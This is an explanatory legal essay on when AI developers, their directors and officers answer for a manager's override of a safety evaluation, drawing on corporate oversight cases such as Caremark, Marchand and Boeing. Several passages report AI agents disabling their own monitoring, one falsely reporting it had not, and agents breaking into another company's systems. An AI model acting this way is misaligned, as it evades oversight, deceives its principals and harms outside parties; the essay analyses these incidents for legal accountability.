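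Later courts have been wary of combining what different employees knew. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a civil case about false claims for government money, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected a jury instruction that allowed this. The court was concerned that a company could be liable for a knowing falsehood when no one in it knew the claim was false. In securities fraud cases, some courts look for an individual with the necessary intent, while others accept that a plaintiff may sometimes prove the company's intent without naming anyone.

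These objections are persuasive for offenses that depend on dishonesty, but less so for simple duties to report or record something, where only the company can combine the separate pieces of information. Variant A does not require settling this debate, because the release manager personally knew the record was false.

### Rules under which disobedience helps

California law gives a disobeyed employer much more protection when a plaintiff seeks punitive damages. Under Civil Code section 3294, the plaintiff must show "oppression, fraud, or malice" by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. Under subdivision (b), an employer can owe punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if it knew the employee was unfit and consciously disregarded the danger, if it authorized or ratified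 the conduct, or if it was itself guilty of malice. In a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have had that knowledge or malice, or given the approval.

California's Supreme Court explained who counts as a managing agent in *White v. Ultramar* (1999). A convenience store worker claimed the company had fired them for testifying at a colleague's unemployment hearing. The zone manager who made the decision supervised eight stores and at least 65 employees. The court held that managing agents are people with substantial independent authority whose decisions ultimately determine corporate policy, and that the power to hire and fire is not enough by itself. The zone manager qualified because she had wide discretion over the stores and over company policy.

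A release manager who applies the board's checklist to one launch at a time probably does not set policy in this sense. That could change if the manager decides which tests the company generally requires, or has waived them so often that the waivers have become the real standard. The risk of punitive damages therefore gives a developer a reason to limit its release managers' discretion. If an officer who knows of the waiver defends or rewards it after the harm occurs, the plaintiff can also argue that the company ratified it.

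The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, takes a comparable approach in criminal law. For most serious offenses, section 2.07 allows a corporation to be convicted only if the board or a "high managerial agent" authorized, requested, commanded, performed or recklessly tolerated the offense. High managerial agents are officers and others whose duties are important enough that their conduct can fairly represent company policy. For minor violations, and for offenses in other statutes that plainly target corporations, an ordinary employee's act is enough. The company can then usually defend itself by proving that the high managerial agent responsible for the subject used due diligence to prevent the offense.

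Section 2.07 is law only in the states that have adopted a version of it, and federal courts do not follow it. The table assumes that the waiver was malicious enough for punitive damages and was part of a serious offense, so only the company's responsibility is in doubt.

| Variant | California punitive damages | Conviction under the Model Penal Code's main rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: the manager hides the waiver | Unlikely, unless the manager in practice sets release policy | Unlikely, for the same reason |
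| B: the vice president knows and stays silent | Possible if the vice president is an officer or managing agent and approved the launch despite the danger | Possible if the vice president is a high managerial agent who recklessly tolerated the offense |
| C: the chief executive's deadline leaves no time | Possible if the chief executive consciously disregarded the danger | Possible if the chief executive recklessly tolerated the offense |

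Federal discrimination law gives employers a defense against punitive damages even when the disobedient employee is a manager. In *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), a woman claimed that her employer had denied her a promotion because of her sex. The US Supreme Court held that an employer does not owe punitive damages for a manager's discriminatory decision if the decision was contrary to the employer's good-faith efforts to comply with the law. The Court worried that the older rule, which made employers pay such damages whenever a manager acted within the scope of employment, would discourage antidiscrimination programs.

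*Kolstad* concerns discrimination, so it does not apply to the $40 million claim. It could apply if a manager at the developer ignored company rules and deliberately used a model to reject job applicants of one sex. The applicants could still recover compensation, but the developer might avoid punitive damages. A written policy alone would probably not be enough, since lower courts have generally looked for evidence that the employer put it into practice, for example through training and a working complaints procedure.

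### Fault that belongs to no one in particular

Sometimes an outsider cannot find out which employee was at fault. A product liability claim does not require this, because a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if the company was not careless. The damaged business would argue that the fault in the model is the defect, and would not need to know that a second evaluation existed or who waived it. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff can show that the product's design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

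Product liability applies only if a court accepts that the model, or the software built around it, is a product and not a service. It generally covers injury and damage to other property, so a business that lost only revenue would again have difficulty. Petrin notes in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (2026) that foreseeability still matters, because it helps determine whether a design is defective. Still, judges have let claims of this kind proceed. Petrin cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal court in Florida largely refused to dismiss a mother's suit over her son's suicide after he had used the company's chatbot. The parties later settled.

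Petrin, who teaches corporate law at York University in Toronto, thinks AI will make the usual way of attributing fault harder to apply. Except under strict liability, a company has traditionally been liable only if a person did wrong and the law attributes that wrong to the company. As AI systems take over more of the work, people may not understand or foresee what the systems do, and harm may come from a combination of models, procedures and many small decisions. If a plaintiff cannot show that any person did wrong, the claim against the company fails too.

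His solution is for courts to ask whether the company as a whole met an objective standard of care, whatever any individual did or knew. He finds some support for this in American decisions that combine the acts or states of mind of several employees. In one of them, *Romo v. Ford Motor Company* (2002), which concerned a fatal rollover, a California appeals court accepted that a jury could find malice in a company's decisions without tracing it to one officer or committee. The US Supreme Court later vacated the judgment so that the state court could reconsider the size of the punitive award.

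Petrin considers the liability gaps narrow, because plaintiffs can usually trace AI harm to a failure in design, testing, warnings or supervision. Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) also concludes that AI disrupts traditional liability less than many people assume. In *Corporate Accountability for AI* (2026), Petrin prefers enterprise-level duties to both strict liability and treating AI as a legal person.

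The invented case is not one of the hard ones, since a human waived the test, but Petrin's approach would still change the argument. The business could accept the developer's account of its disobedient manager and reply that a careful company would not let one person waive a critical test unnoticed. Ordinary negligence law already allows a version of this claim, because a company has its own duty to organize and supervise its work with care. Petrin's approach would make a greater difference when information gets lost within a company, as when OpenAI failed to connect what different teams knew about its agents' message board. A plaintiff in such a case might struggle to show that any one employee was careless, but could plausibly argue that the company should have had a better way to pass on warnings.

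The standard of care is difficult to set, since no court has decided how many evaluations a careful developer runs or who may waive them. Until one does, a company's own rules and those of its competitors will probably serve as evidence of what care requires.

### When the disobedient subordinate is an AI agent

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which the subordinate was an AI agent. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent making a repair turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team. It had treated an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search as a reason to suppress the alerts. Another agent, moving a program to a new system, removed the program's monitoring to match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not.

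If employees had done this, lawyers would argue about whether the employees reasonably believed they had authority. An employee who stretched an instruction about messages to cover security alerts would probably lose that argument, but the employer would still be vicariously liable for any resulting tort.

Unlike a manager, an AI agent cannot be an employee whose torts the employer is liable for, because an "agent" in the legal sense must be a person, which includes companies but not software. Courts treat the AI as a tool and examine what the company did with it. A tribunal in British Columbia, for example, held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its website chatbot gave a customer. In a suit over the disabled alerts, a plaintiff would ask why the agent had permission to change security settings, how clearly staff had instructed it and how quickly anyone could have noticed.

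Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending such a suit by saying that the AI acted on its own. Defendants can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, argues that developers should not escape negligence merely because the exact path to the harm was new or obscure. This seems right for a developer whose agents have already disabled monitoring twice, because the developer knows that agents misread instructions even if it cannot predict which one they will misread next.

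For some harms from AI agents, it is also unclear whether the developer or the user should pay. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that this depend on how the user and the system interacted. If the system was purely a tool, ordinary rules on defects and warnings would apply. If the user and the system planned the task together, a court would examine control, as it does when someone hires an independent contractor. When OpenAI's staff use OpenAI's own agents internally, the company is both developer and user, so an injured outsider does not need to establish which of the two should pay.

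Criminal law has a larger gap. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, points out that American corporate liability requires a human being with a guilty mind, and that the narrower English rule requires that person to be a senior manager. He argues that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, their actions would have been a series of crimes if a person had committed them, yet no offense clearly fitted the company's conduct. The same gap would appear in the invented case if an AI agent, rather than the release manager, had marked the second evaluation complete. If no employee knew that the record was false, even the collective-knowledge rule would not establish that the company knew.

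The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes to close the gap by treating an AI system much like an employee of the company that controls and benefits from it, so that the system's conduct would count as the company's. Slabe objects that this would ignore the quality of the company's precautions, and that courts would have to infer a state of mind from patterns of harmful behavior. He would instead create an offense of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI system that the company developed and deployed, including for internal use. Prosecutors would have to prove the harm and its link to the system, and the company could avoid conviction by proving it had taken reasonable precautions.

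The offense Slabe describes would give a developer a full defense for properly enforcing its safety rules, which *Hilton Hotels* did not give the hotel company. But the developer would have to prove its innocence on the main point in dispute, a requirement many American lawyers would resist. The offense also covers only harm by AI systems, so a developer whose human manager lied about a test would still face the older, stricter rule.

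## When do directors answer for an override they did not order?

If the developer in the invented case has to pay $40 million because a manager waived a test, its shareholders bear the loss, and some may want the directors to reimburse the company. The manager's fault makes the company liable, but not its directors. Delaware courts look at each director's own conduct, especially what the director knew and whether they honestly tried to stay informed.

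### From trust in employees to a duty to find out

In the 1950s, managers at Allis-Chalmers, a large maker of electrical equipment, fixed prices with competitors. The company had more than 30,000 employees and left pricing to the lowest level of management that could handle it, so the board had little to do with individual prices. The company and four employees who were not directors pleaded guilty to federal antitrust charges, and shareholders sued the directors over the losses. According to the court's opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Shareholder litigation*, no evidence emerged that any director knew of the price-fixing or of facts that should have alerted the board. The plaintiffs then argued instead that the directors were liable because they had done nothing to detect or prevent such conduct.

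In 1963, the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* that directors could trust their employees until something gave them cause for suspicion, and did not have to run "a corporate system of espionage". The federal government had obtained orders against the company over price-fixing in 1937, but few of the directors knew about them, and those few believed the company had done nothing wrong. Under this reasoning, a board that asked no questions faced little risk of liability.

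In 1996 Chancellor William Allen, the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specializes in corporate disputes, read the 1963 decision more narrowly. Employees of Caremark, a health care company, had allegedly paid doctors to refer patients, which cost the company about $250 million. Allen had only to decide whether to approve a settlement, but he also explained what directors owe. They must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system that can alert them to violations of law, and they are liable only for a sustained or systematic failure to do so. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes Allen as calling this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

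The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The court said directors can be liable if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up but consciously fail to monitor it, which includes ignoring the red flags it produces. AmSouth's directors won because the bank had a reasonable system, even though employees had not made it work.

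On both routes, directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. Akin Gump, a law firm, explains that this is why the court classed the duty of oversight as part of the duty of loyalty. Delaware allows a company's charter to free directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross negligence, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Most large companies have such a clause, so a shareholder who proves only that the board was careless about model testing will usually recover nothing from its members.

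### Blue Bell and the board that never heard about listeria

In early 2015, ice cream contaminated with listeria killed three people. The manufacturer, Blue Bell Creameries of Texas, recalled all its products, shut down all its plants and laid off over a third of its workforce, according to Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. A shareholder, Jack Marchand, sued the company's directors and officers. His central allegation, according to VanHofwegen's summary of *Marchand v. Barnhill*, was that management had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak and the board's minutes did not mention them.

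The Court of Chancery dismissed the case against Blue Bell's directors because the board met every month and heard reports on operations. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), a unanimous Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision. Marchand alleged that the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety, and left management to decide whether to report on it. A JD Supra commentary quotes Strine's view that the duty of oversight "would be a chimera" if such operational reports were enough when compliance is "essential and mission critical". Food safety was mission critical for Blue Bell because the company made only ice cream.

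Blue Bell also argued that it followed federal and state food rules. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) reports the court's reply that this did not show that the board itself monitored food safety. Plant inspections, for example, do not show board oversight if the findings never reach the board.

The case then took almost seven more years to reach trial. According to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026), a special committee of the board investigated the claims and took them over, so the company was, unusually, suing its own leaders. In 2024, the committee handed the case back to the estate of Marchand, who had died two years earlier. Blue Bell argued that a $60 million settlement of a related suit in 2020 had ended the case, but Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook disagreed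 in December 2025. By then Paul Kruse, the former chief executive, had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor over the outbreak and paid a fine.

The trial opened on February 24, 2026. Kruse testified that Blue Bell's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports from the plants. He also described twice-weekly staff and production meetings, and monthly board meetings with detailed minutes (Bloomberg Law, *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices*, 2026). Cook wanted to know more precisely what the leaders had known about the danger, and when. He seemed especially interested in the Army's complaints about the plants before the outbreak (Bloomberg Law, *Blue Bell Executive Grilled on US Army's Sanitation Concerns*, 2026).

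The trial ended in late March. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), the directors would very probably win, although testimony about the reporting system had troubled the court. Cook does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Until he does, the case shows what a shareholder must allege to reach trial, but not what evidence is enough to prove bad faith.

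The Blue Bell trial seems to be the first oversight trial in Delaware to finish. Bloomberg Law describes it as the first to be held, but Yehonatan Shiman, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page, points to an earlier one, which began in July 2025 over an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers. That case settled for $190 million before the trial finished.

### Two suits against Boeing's directors

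Two Boeing 737 MAX airplanes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors, and in 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed the oversight claims to proceed. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains that the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and received no regular reports on it. The case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to the company. Boeing also agreed to create an Aerospace Safety Committee, to keep at least three directors with relevant expertise, and to have different people serve as chief executive and chair.

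In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off another 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member suffered minor injuries. To repair some rivets, workers at a Boeing factory had removed the four bolts that held the plug, and had not put them back. They closed the plug without a quality inspection and made no record of having opened it. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs. A federal audit then found 97 alleged breaches of regulations at Boeing and its supplier Spirit. Nothing suggests that the workers deliberately defied an order, but the case matters to directors because, as in an override, people far below the board left out a check and the record that would have revealed the omission.

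Shareholders sued again, arguing that a company with Boeing's history should face stricter liability. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026) describes this theory. Justice Morgan Zurn dismissed the case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026), on August 13, 2026. Because the shareholders had not asked the board to sue, they had to show that most of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability and so could not have considered such a request impartially.

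Since the first settlement, the board had discussed airplane safety at every meeting. The Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The shareholders obtained the reports that the board and committee had received, and spent 95 pages of their complaint on alleged red flags. Zurn objected that the shareholders' theory could turn thorough reporting, which the law is meant to encourage, into evidence of disloyalty.

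In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and Weiden read Zurn's opinion as setting four conditions that a warning must meet to count as a red flag. Different warnings at Boeing failed different conditions.

| A red flag must | Warnings that failed this condition |
| --- | --- |
| Show a need to act so clear that ignoring it implies conscious disregard of duty | Reports that employees were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps, because management was working on the problem |
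| Have actually reached the directors | Regulators' letters about missing records of removed parts: the board knew that Boeing had received letters, but not what they were about |
| Point to misconduct similar to what caused the harm | Reports of debris left in aircraft, unapproved parts, poor control of tools and retaliation against inspectors |
| Concern more than routine business risk | Reports of inexperienced workers, defects from suppliers and work done out of sequence |

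The wrongly certified steps are the closest parallel to the hypothetical release manager's false record. Boeing employees "stamp" a manufacturing step to certify that it is complete, and some had stamped steps incorrectly. According to a 2023 report, the problem had remained steady since 2021 and the company's efforts had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn still did not consider it a red flag, because the same reports described new training, simpler instructions and research into the causes. Directors may therefore avoid liability for a recurring violation if management keeps telling them, credibly enough, that it is working on a solution.

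The shareholders also argued that the board had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or lawfully. They compared their case to a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive dominated the board and had allegedly deliberately broken mine safety laws to cut costs. Zurn found the comparison weak because the shareholders did not claim that the targets themselves were illegal, and Boeing's records showed that management had postponed them when problems arose.

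A federal court in Virginia had already allowed securities claims over the same events to proceed. Zurn did not think this helped the shareholders, because the federal court was considering whether Boeing had told the truth about its oversight rather than the oversight itself. An AI company's directors could similarly defeat an oversight claim and still face a suit over what the company told investors about its safety testing.

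### Business risks and known violations

Much of the Boeing decision depends on the difference between taking a bad risk and breaking the law. The leading case on that difference concerns SolarWinds, whose network software many companies and government agencies used. The public learned in 2020 that hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's updates. Shareholders alleged that the board had not discussed cybersecurity in the two years after the company went public. The Court of Chancery dismissed their claim in 2022, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the next year.

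In the SolarWinds case, which Zurn quotes, the court reasoned that if no statute or regulation requires particular precautions, how hard a company works to keep criminals out is a question of business risk for the board to judge. The court knew of no Delaware case that had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor such a risk, though it could imagine an extreme example of such liability.

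Courts defer to directors on business risk because shareholders expect directors to take chances, and because a judge who already knows the outcome is badly placed to assess whether a risk was sensible. Courts do not defer in the same way on breaches of law. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that directors have no discretion to disobey clear legal obligations.

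In *Brewer v. Turner* (2025), a case about overdraft fees at Regions Bank, directors learned of a violation and let it continue. According to Yim and colleagues, they took a year and a half to end the illegal practice while they worked out how to replace the revenue. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick held that this delay supported an inference of bad faith, even though the directors had not ignored the problem. She also accepted a disgruntled former executive's complaint as a red flag, and held that several warnings could together amount to red flags even if none did alone.

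The cases differ because the Regions directors seem to have chosen to keep breaking the law for money, whereas Boeing's board was trying, without much success, to reduce violations. Even so, Yim and colleagues see the Boeing decision as a shift toward the older view that oversight claims should rarely survive. Both cases ended in trial-court rulings on whether the complaint was adequate, so a judge with an AI case could find support in either.

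The first, more basic route to liability also remains open. In September 2025 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss claims, in a case about the company Teligent, that the directors had utterly failed to oversee compliance (Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026)).

### Model safety and the boards of AI companies

No Delaware court had decided a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk when *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) surveyed the subject in May, and none appears to have done so by early December.

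A plaintiff would probably begin by arguing that model safety is mission critical. This should be easy to establish at Anthropic or OpenAI, which depend on their models about as heavily as Blue Bell depended on ice cream. The argument could also work at Microsoft or Alphabet, where AI is one business among several, because Boeing has more than one business too and airplane safety was clearly critical there. It is harder to say what compliance a court would expect the board to monitor, because Blue Bell and Boeing had detailed safety regulations to follow, while much of AI companies' model testing is still voluntary.

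Under the first route, directors need only have made an honest attempt to set up a reporting system, even where a subject is mission critical. It would be hard to argue that OpenAI has no such system, because it has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release. But a committee is a much weaker defense if management decides what it hears. After the Hugging Face break-in, a shareholder would ask whether any rule required the staff who had seen the agents' message board to tell their leaders, and whether serious observations had to reach the committee.

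The second route would be harder for that shareholder. In the Boeing case, Zurn disregarded individual accounts of retaliation because the plaintiffs had not alleged that the board knew of them, or that it had failed in bad faith to set up channels that would have informed it. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned about poor monitoring emailed top executives, and nothing published shows that their warnings reached the directors. The executives who received the emails, however, have their own oversight duties as officers.

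OpenAI's directors now know that its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. If agents escaped from another poorly monitored evaluation and attacked another company, the first incident would be similar enough to count as a warning, and the directors would have to show what they had done about it. They could still argue that it was a warning only of a business risk, since it is unclear whether OpenAI itself committed any offense in the first incident.

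A statutory duty would weaken that defense. If the hypothetical developer's second evaluation is only an internal rule, whether to run it is a decision about how much risk to accept, much like SolarWinds' decisions about security spending. But California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. If the developer promises the second evaluation in its framework, skipping it may break the law, and directors who knowingly allow this are no longer just making a business judgment. Unfortunately, this means a developer can protect its directors by promising less in its framework.

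Directors of a benefit corporation may weigh other interests against profit, but, as Anthropic acknowledges, this status does not make them directly accountable to the other people their decisions affect. Under Delaware's statute, unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest does not act in bad faith merely by striking the wrong balance. Directors who weighed a missed test against a launch date and chose the launch could rely on this extra protection.

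The status may still help a plaintiff establish what is mission critical. A company whose charter commits it to developing AI responsibly would have difficulty arguing that model safety is not. OpenAI's charter term on safety, which comes from its agreement with California, could matter more because it limits directors to considering the mission. A director who knowingly approved skipping a test to earn revenue would therefore violate the charter, and might struggle to defend the decision as a business judgment.

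These arrangements can change. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement, should its structure hinder a public offering. It also reports that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can terminate the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board.

SpaceX's directors have stronger protection because the company is incorporated in Texas. A lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Law says Texas statutes presume that directors act in good faith, and plaintiffs must show fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. Delaware courts also presume good faith, but they developed that presumption themselves and can adjust it from case to case.

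### The waived evaluation

Suppose the invented developer's board has a safety committee that receives a report on every release. In variant A, the manager marks the second evaluation as complete, and the report repeats the false entry. The directors are almost certainly not liable. A claim on the first route fails because they have a reporting system, and a claim on the second fails because they saw no warning. The company still has to pay for the damage, but the law does not attribute the manager's knowledge to the directors.

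Directors therefore have protection when an override is well hidden, as the Allis-Chalmers board did when employees fixed prices in secret. Since *Caremark*, however, directors can rely on their ignorance only if they made an honest effort to be informed. If the invented board approved the two-evaluation rule but never asked anyone to report whether staff followed it, its position would be closer to that of Blue Bell's board. The directors would also be more exposed to liability if they had already learned of false entries in earlier release records. One false entry might look like a mistake, but under McCormick's reasoning several could amount to a red flag.

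In variant B, the vice president learns of the waiver before launch and tells nobody more senior. This does not change the directors' position before the damage, because the vice president's knowledge, like the manager's, is not attributed to them. It may matter afterward, because an investigation will probably uncover the vice president's silence, and the directors will then know where their reporting system failed. If the board then lets similar waivers that break the law continue for a year because stopping would delay profitable releases, its conduct begins to resemble that of the Regions directors.

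Variant C is the riskiest for directors because the chief executive set a deadline that left too little time for the second evaluation. Chief executives usually sit on the board, so one director may already know that the deadline and the evaluation conflicted. One director's knowledge is not enough for a shareholder who has to disqualify most of the board, unless the other directors depend too heavily on the chief executive to judge the matter impartially. The outcome will therefore probably depend on what the other directors knew.

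If the directors knew only that the schedule was ambitious, the Boeing decision protects them. They may have known more, for example from a memo to the committee explaining that staff could not finish the second evaluation before the launch. If only an internal rule required that evaluation, a court would probably still treat their silence as a business judgment, since the board was free to repeal the rule. If the law required it, the directors knowingly let the chief executive break the law to meet the launch date, and a claim against them could well survive.

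### Arguments about the high bar

Defenders of the bad-faith requirement argue that directors cannot prevent every failure in a company with thousands of employees. The law firm Wachtell Lipton writes in *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that Delaware requires only a good-faith effort, not omniscience or infallibility. If a lower bar for liability made every report of a problem potential evidence against the directors, a cautious board might also ask for fewer reports, and managers might make the remaining ones vaguer. This is the best argument for the result in the Boeing case. AI companies in particular need evaluators to record bad news and boards to read it.

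Even with this requirement, directors who lose a motion to dismiss face years of litigation, and many settle. Besides the Boeing and Meta settlements, a suit accusing directors at Cencora, a drug distributor, of ignoring suspicious opioid shipments settled for $111 million. The first Boeing settlement also gave the board a safety committee and regular reports, neither of which it had before.

Critics worry that directors can satisfy the test too easily. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told Bloomberg Law before the Blue Bell trial that the court could set the standard so high that it "has no real bite". Law firms' advice after the Boeing decision suggests that a lenient standard encourages record-keeping. Wachtell Lipton describes a good-faith oversight effort, "appropriately documented", as protection against liability. Debevoise notes that Boeing's records helped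 the directors because they named a cause, a responsible person and a response for each risk. These details are worth recording, but a company can record them without fixing the problem. Boeing's wrongly certified steps stayed at about the same level for three years while the reports described one improvement after another.

Boeing's directors knew that regulators had sent letters, but they may not have known that the letters were about missing records. The court did not hold this against them. A court applying a more demanding test would ask why they had not found out, especially since the workers who opened the door plug made no record of doing so. In principle, directors who deliberately avoid learning about a problem act in bad faith, but a shareholder will seldom have evidence that the avoidance was deliberate.

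The high bar is therefore easier to defend when someone has deceived the board than when the board has read about the same failure for years. For overrides, its main weakness is that it gives directors a reason to set up a reporting system but little reason to check that the reports are true. In variant A, a board is safe from liability if it reads a monthly slide that lists every evaluation as completed by staff. Sending auditors to compare the release records with the test logs would make the board no safer, and if the auditors found a false entry, the directors would have a warning they must act on.

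## What do executives and middle managers owe the company?

Directors usually avoid liability for a waiver they never hear about, but the people who kept it from them may be liable. Executives and employees have their own duties to the company, including a duty to pass on bad news. Delaware's Court of Chancery has applied the duty of oversight to officers since 2023. Middle managers owe older duties as the company's agents, and some of these are stricter. Companies rarely sue to enforce either set of duties.

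### Officers and their areas of responsibility

Vice Chancellor Laster (2023) held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that officers owe their company a duty of oversight. Shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, who ran human resources at McDonald's from 2015 to 2019, on the company's behalf. They alleged that he had harassed employees and that his department had ignored complaints about harassment by others. Fairhurst argued that the duty did not apply to officers, a point no Delaware court had expressly decided. Laster reasoned that it did apply because officers run a company from day to day, and a board needs them to collect information and pass it on.

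An officer therefore has to make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system, and must either deal with red flags or report them to a more senior officer or the board. The duty generally covers only the officer's own area, which for a chief executive is the whole company. Other officers can leave most problems outside their area to colleagues, but not if they receive credible information that the company is breaking the law. Delaware Business Court Insider (2023) quotes Laster's warning that "a particularly egregious red flag" might require an officer to report a problem in someone else's area.

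As with directors, liability requires bad faith. Officers may also assume that employees are honest unless they have reason to suspect otherwise, so an officer whom the release manager fooled in variant A would not be liable.

Officers owe a separate duty of care when making their own decisions, and they breach it through gross negligence, which is close to recklessness. Charter clauses that spare directors from paying for carelessness cannot protect officers from the company's own claims. The chief executive in variant C, who set a deadline that left no time for the second evaluation, could therefore face a claim that the other directors would not.

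Fairhurst's case never reached trial. The McDonald's shareholders, like those in the later Boeing case, had not asked the board to sue, because they believed the directors themselves faced liability. After the claims against the directors failed, Laster (2023) dismissed the claim against Fairhurst too, in *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1*, about five weeks after upholding it. If an AI company's directors behaved properly but prefer not to sue a disloyal executive, a shareholder usually cannot sue instead.

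### What Teligent's executives kept from the board

The case of Teligent, a maker of generic creams and injectable drugs, is closer to a missed model test. In September 2016 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected the company's main laboratory without notice and reported five possible violations. The board met within a week. Before the meeting, the chief executive, Jason Grenfell-Gardner, emailed the chief scientific officer, Stephen Richardson, to suggest a slide about the inspection. Richardson objected that formal slides would imply that management knew exactly where it was going. He added that the two of them needed "to be aligned on what we say".

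The inspection does not appear in the minutes of that meeting. The first sign that the board discussed the FDA's concerns comes from more than a year later. The violations got worse each year, and Teligent filed for bankruptcy in 2021.

Chancellor McCormick (2025), in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, allowed a claim that the two executives had known of red flags and failed to report them. She dismissed the equivalent claim against the directors. The executives had chosen what the board heard and how to present it, so she could not infer that the directors had understood the danger. She did allow a separate claim that the directors had set up no reporting system.

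McCormick dismissed the claims against the chief financial officer, Damian Finio. Teligent had spent about $3.3 million on a consultant to fix its compliance problems, although Finio recalled telling the board to expect one or two million. He had also ignored his predecessor's suggestion to broaden the charter of the audit committee, which did not cover FDA compliance. McCormick reasoned that compliance with drug rules is not usually a financial risk, and that the plaintiff had not explained what harm came from hiding the cost.

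Like the OpenAI employees who reportedly emailed executives about weak monitoring, some of Teligent's middle managers wanted more caution than their superiors did. The vice president of quality asked the company to buy pocket guides to the FDA's manufacturing rules because some employees had never seen the rules. A training manager called the need for thorough training "a battle that I have fought and lost".

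No court has found Teligent's executives liable. In August 2026, the judge in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* let the defendants seek judgment without a trial only on whether some claims were filed too late, and said she was far from convinced that the other issues could be decided without one (McCormick, 2026). The plaintiff, an administrator appointed in the bankruptcy, was suing in the company's name, so he did not need the old board's consent and could read management's emails. A shareholder in a healthy AI company would have neither advantage.

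### Which executives are responsible for model safety?

At an AI developer, the chief executive would certainly have a duty of oversight for model safety. An officer in charge of research or releases would be in much the same position as Richardson. A chief information security officer would probably be responsible for keeping models contained during tests, and a general counsel for tracking whether the company keeps any legally binding promises in its safety framework. The chief financial officer would normally have no such duty, but that could change if, for example, the budget showed that the company could not be paying for an evaluation the law required.

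These areas overlap. A research team may run the evaluation while a product team sets the launch date and a security team monitors for problems, so each team's head can plausibly say that a missed test was someone else's responsibility. A company can prevent this by assigning each required evaluation to one officer in writing. That would make it easier for the other officers to ignore the evaluation, but without a named officer, the chief executive may be the only one clearly responsible.

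If an officer in charge of testing had received the OpenAI employees' warnings, the emails would probably count as red flags, which Laster defines broadly as information that is material to the officer's duties or that a senior officer or the board would want to have. But to win, a plaintiff must also show that the officer knew of evidence of misconduct and consciously failed to act. Teligent's executives had letters from a regulator listing violations. An email saying the company should monitor its models more closely is much weaker evidence if no rule required closer monitoring.

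### Where officer status ends

Delaware's corporation statute lets each company set its offices through its bylaws or board resolutions. A separate statute determines which officers of a Delaware company must answer fiduciary claims in the state's courts. It covers the president, the chief executive, the chief operating, financial, legal and accounting officers, the controller and the treasurer. It also covers executives named in securities filings as among the company's highest paid, and anyone who agrees in writing to be treated as an officer.

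This list does not include a head of safety or a chief scientist by title. Either could owe an officer's duties and still dispute a Delaware court's power to hear the case, so a developer that wants its head of safety to be clearly accountable should get that written agreement. The release manager in the invented case is almost certainly not an officer, but the vice president might be.

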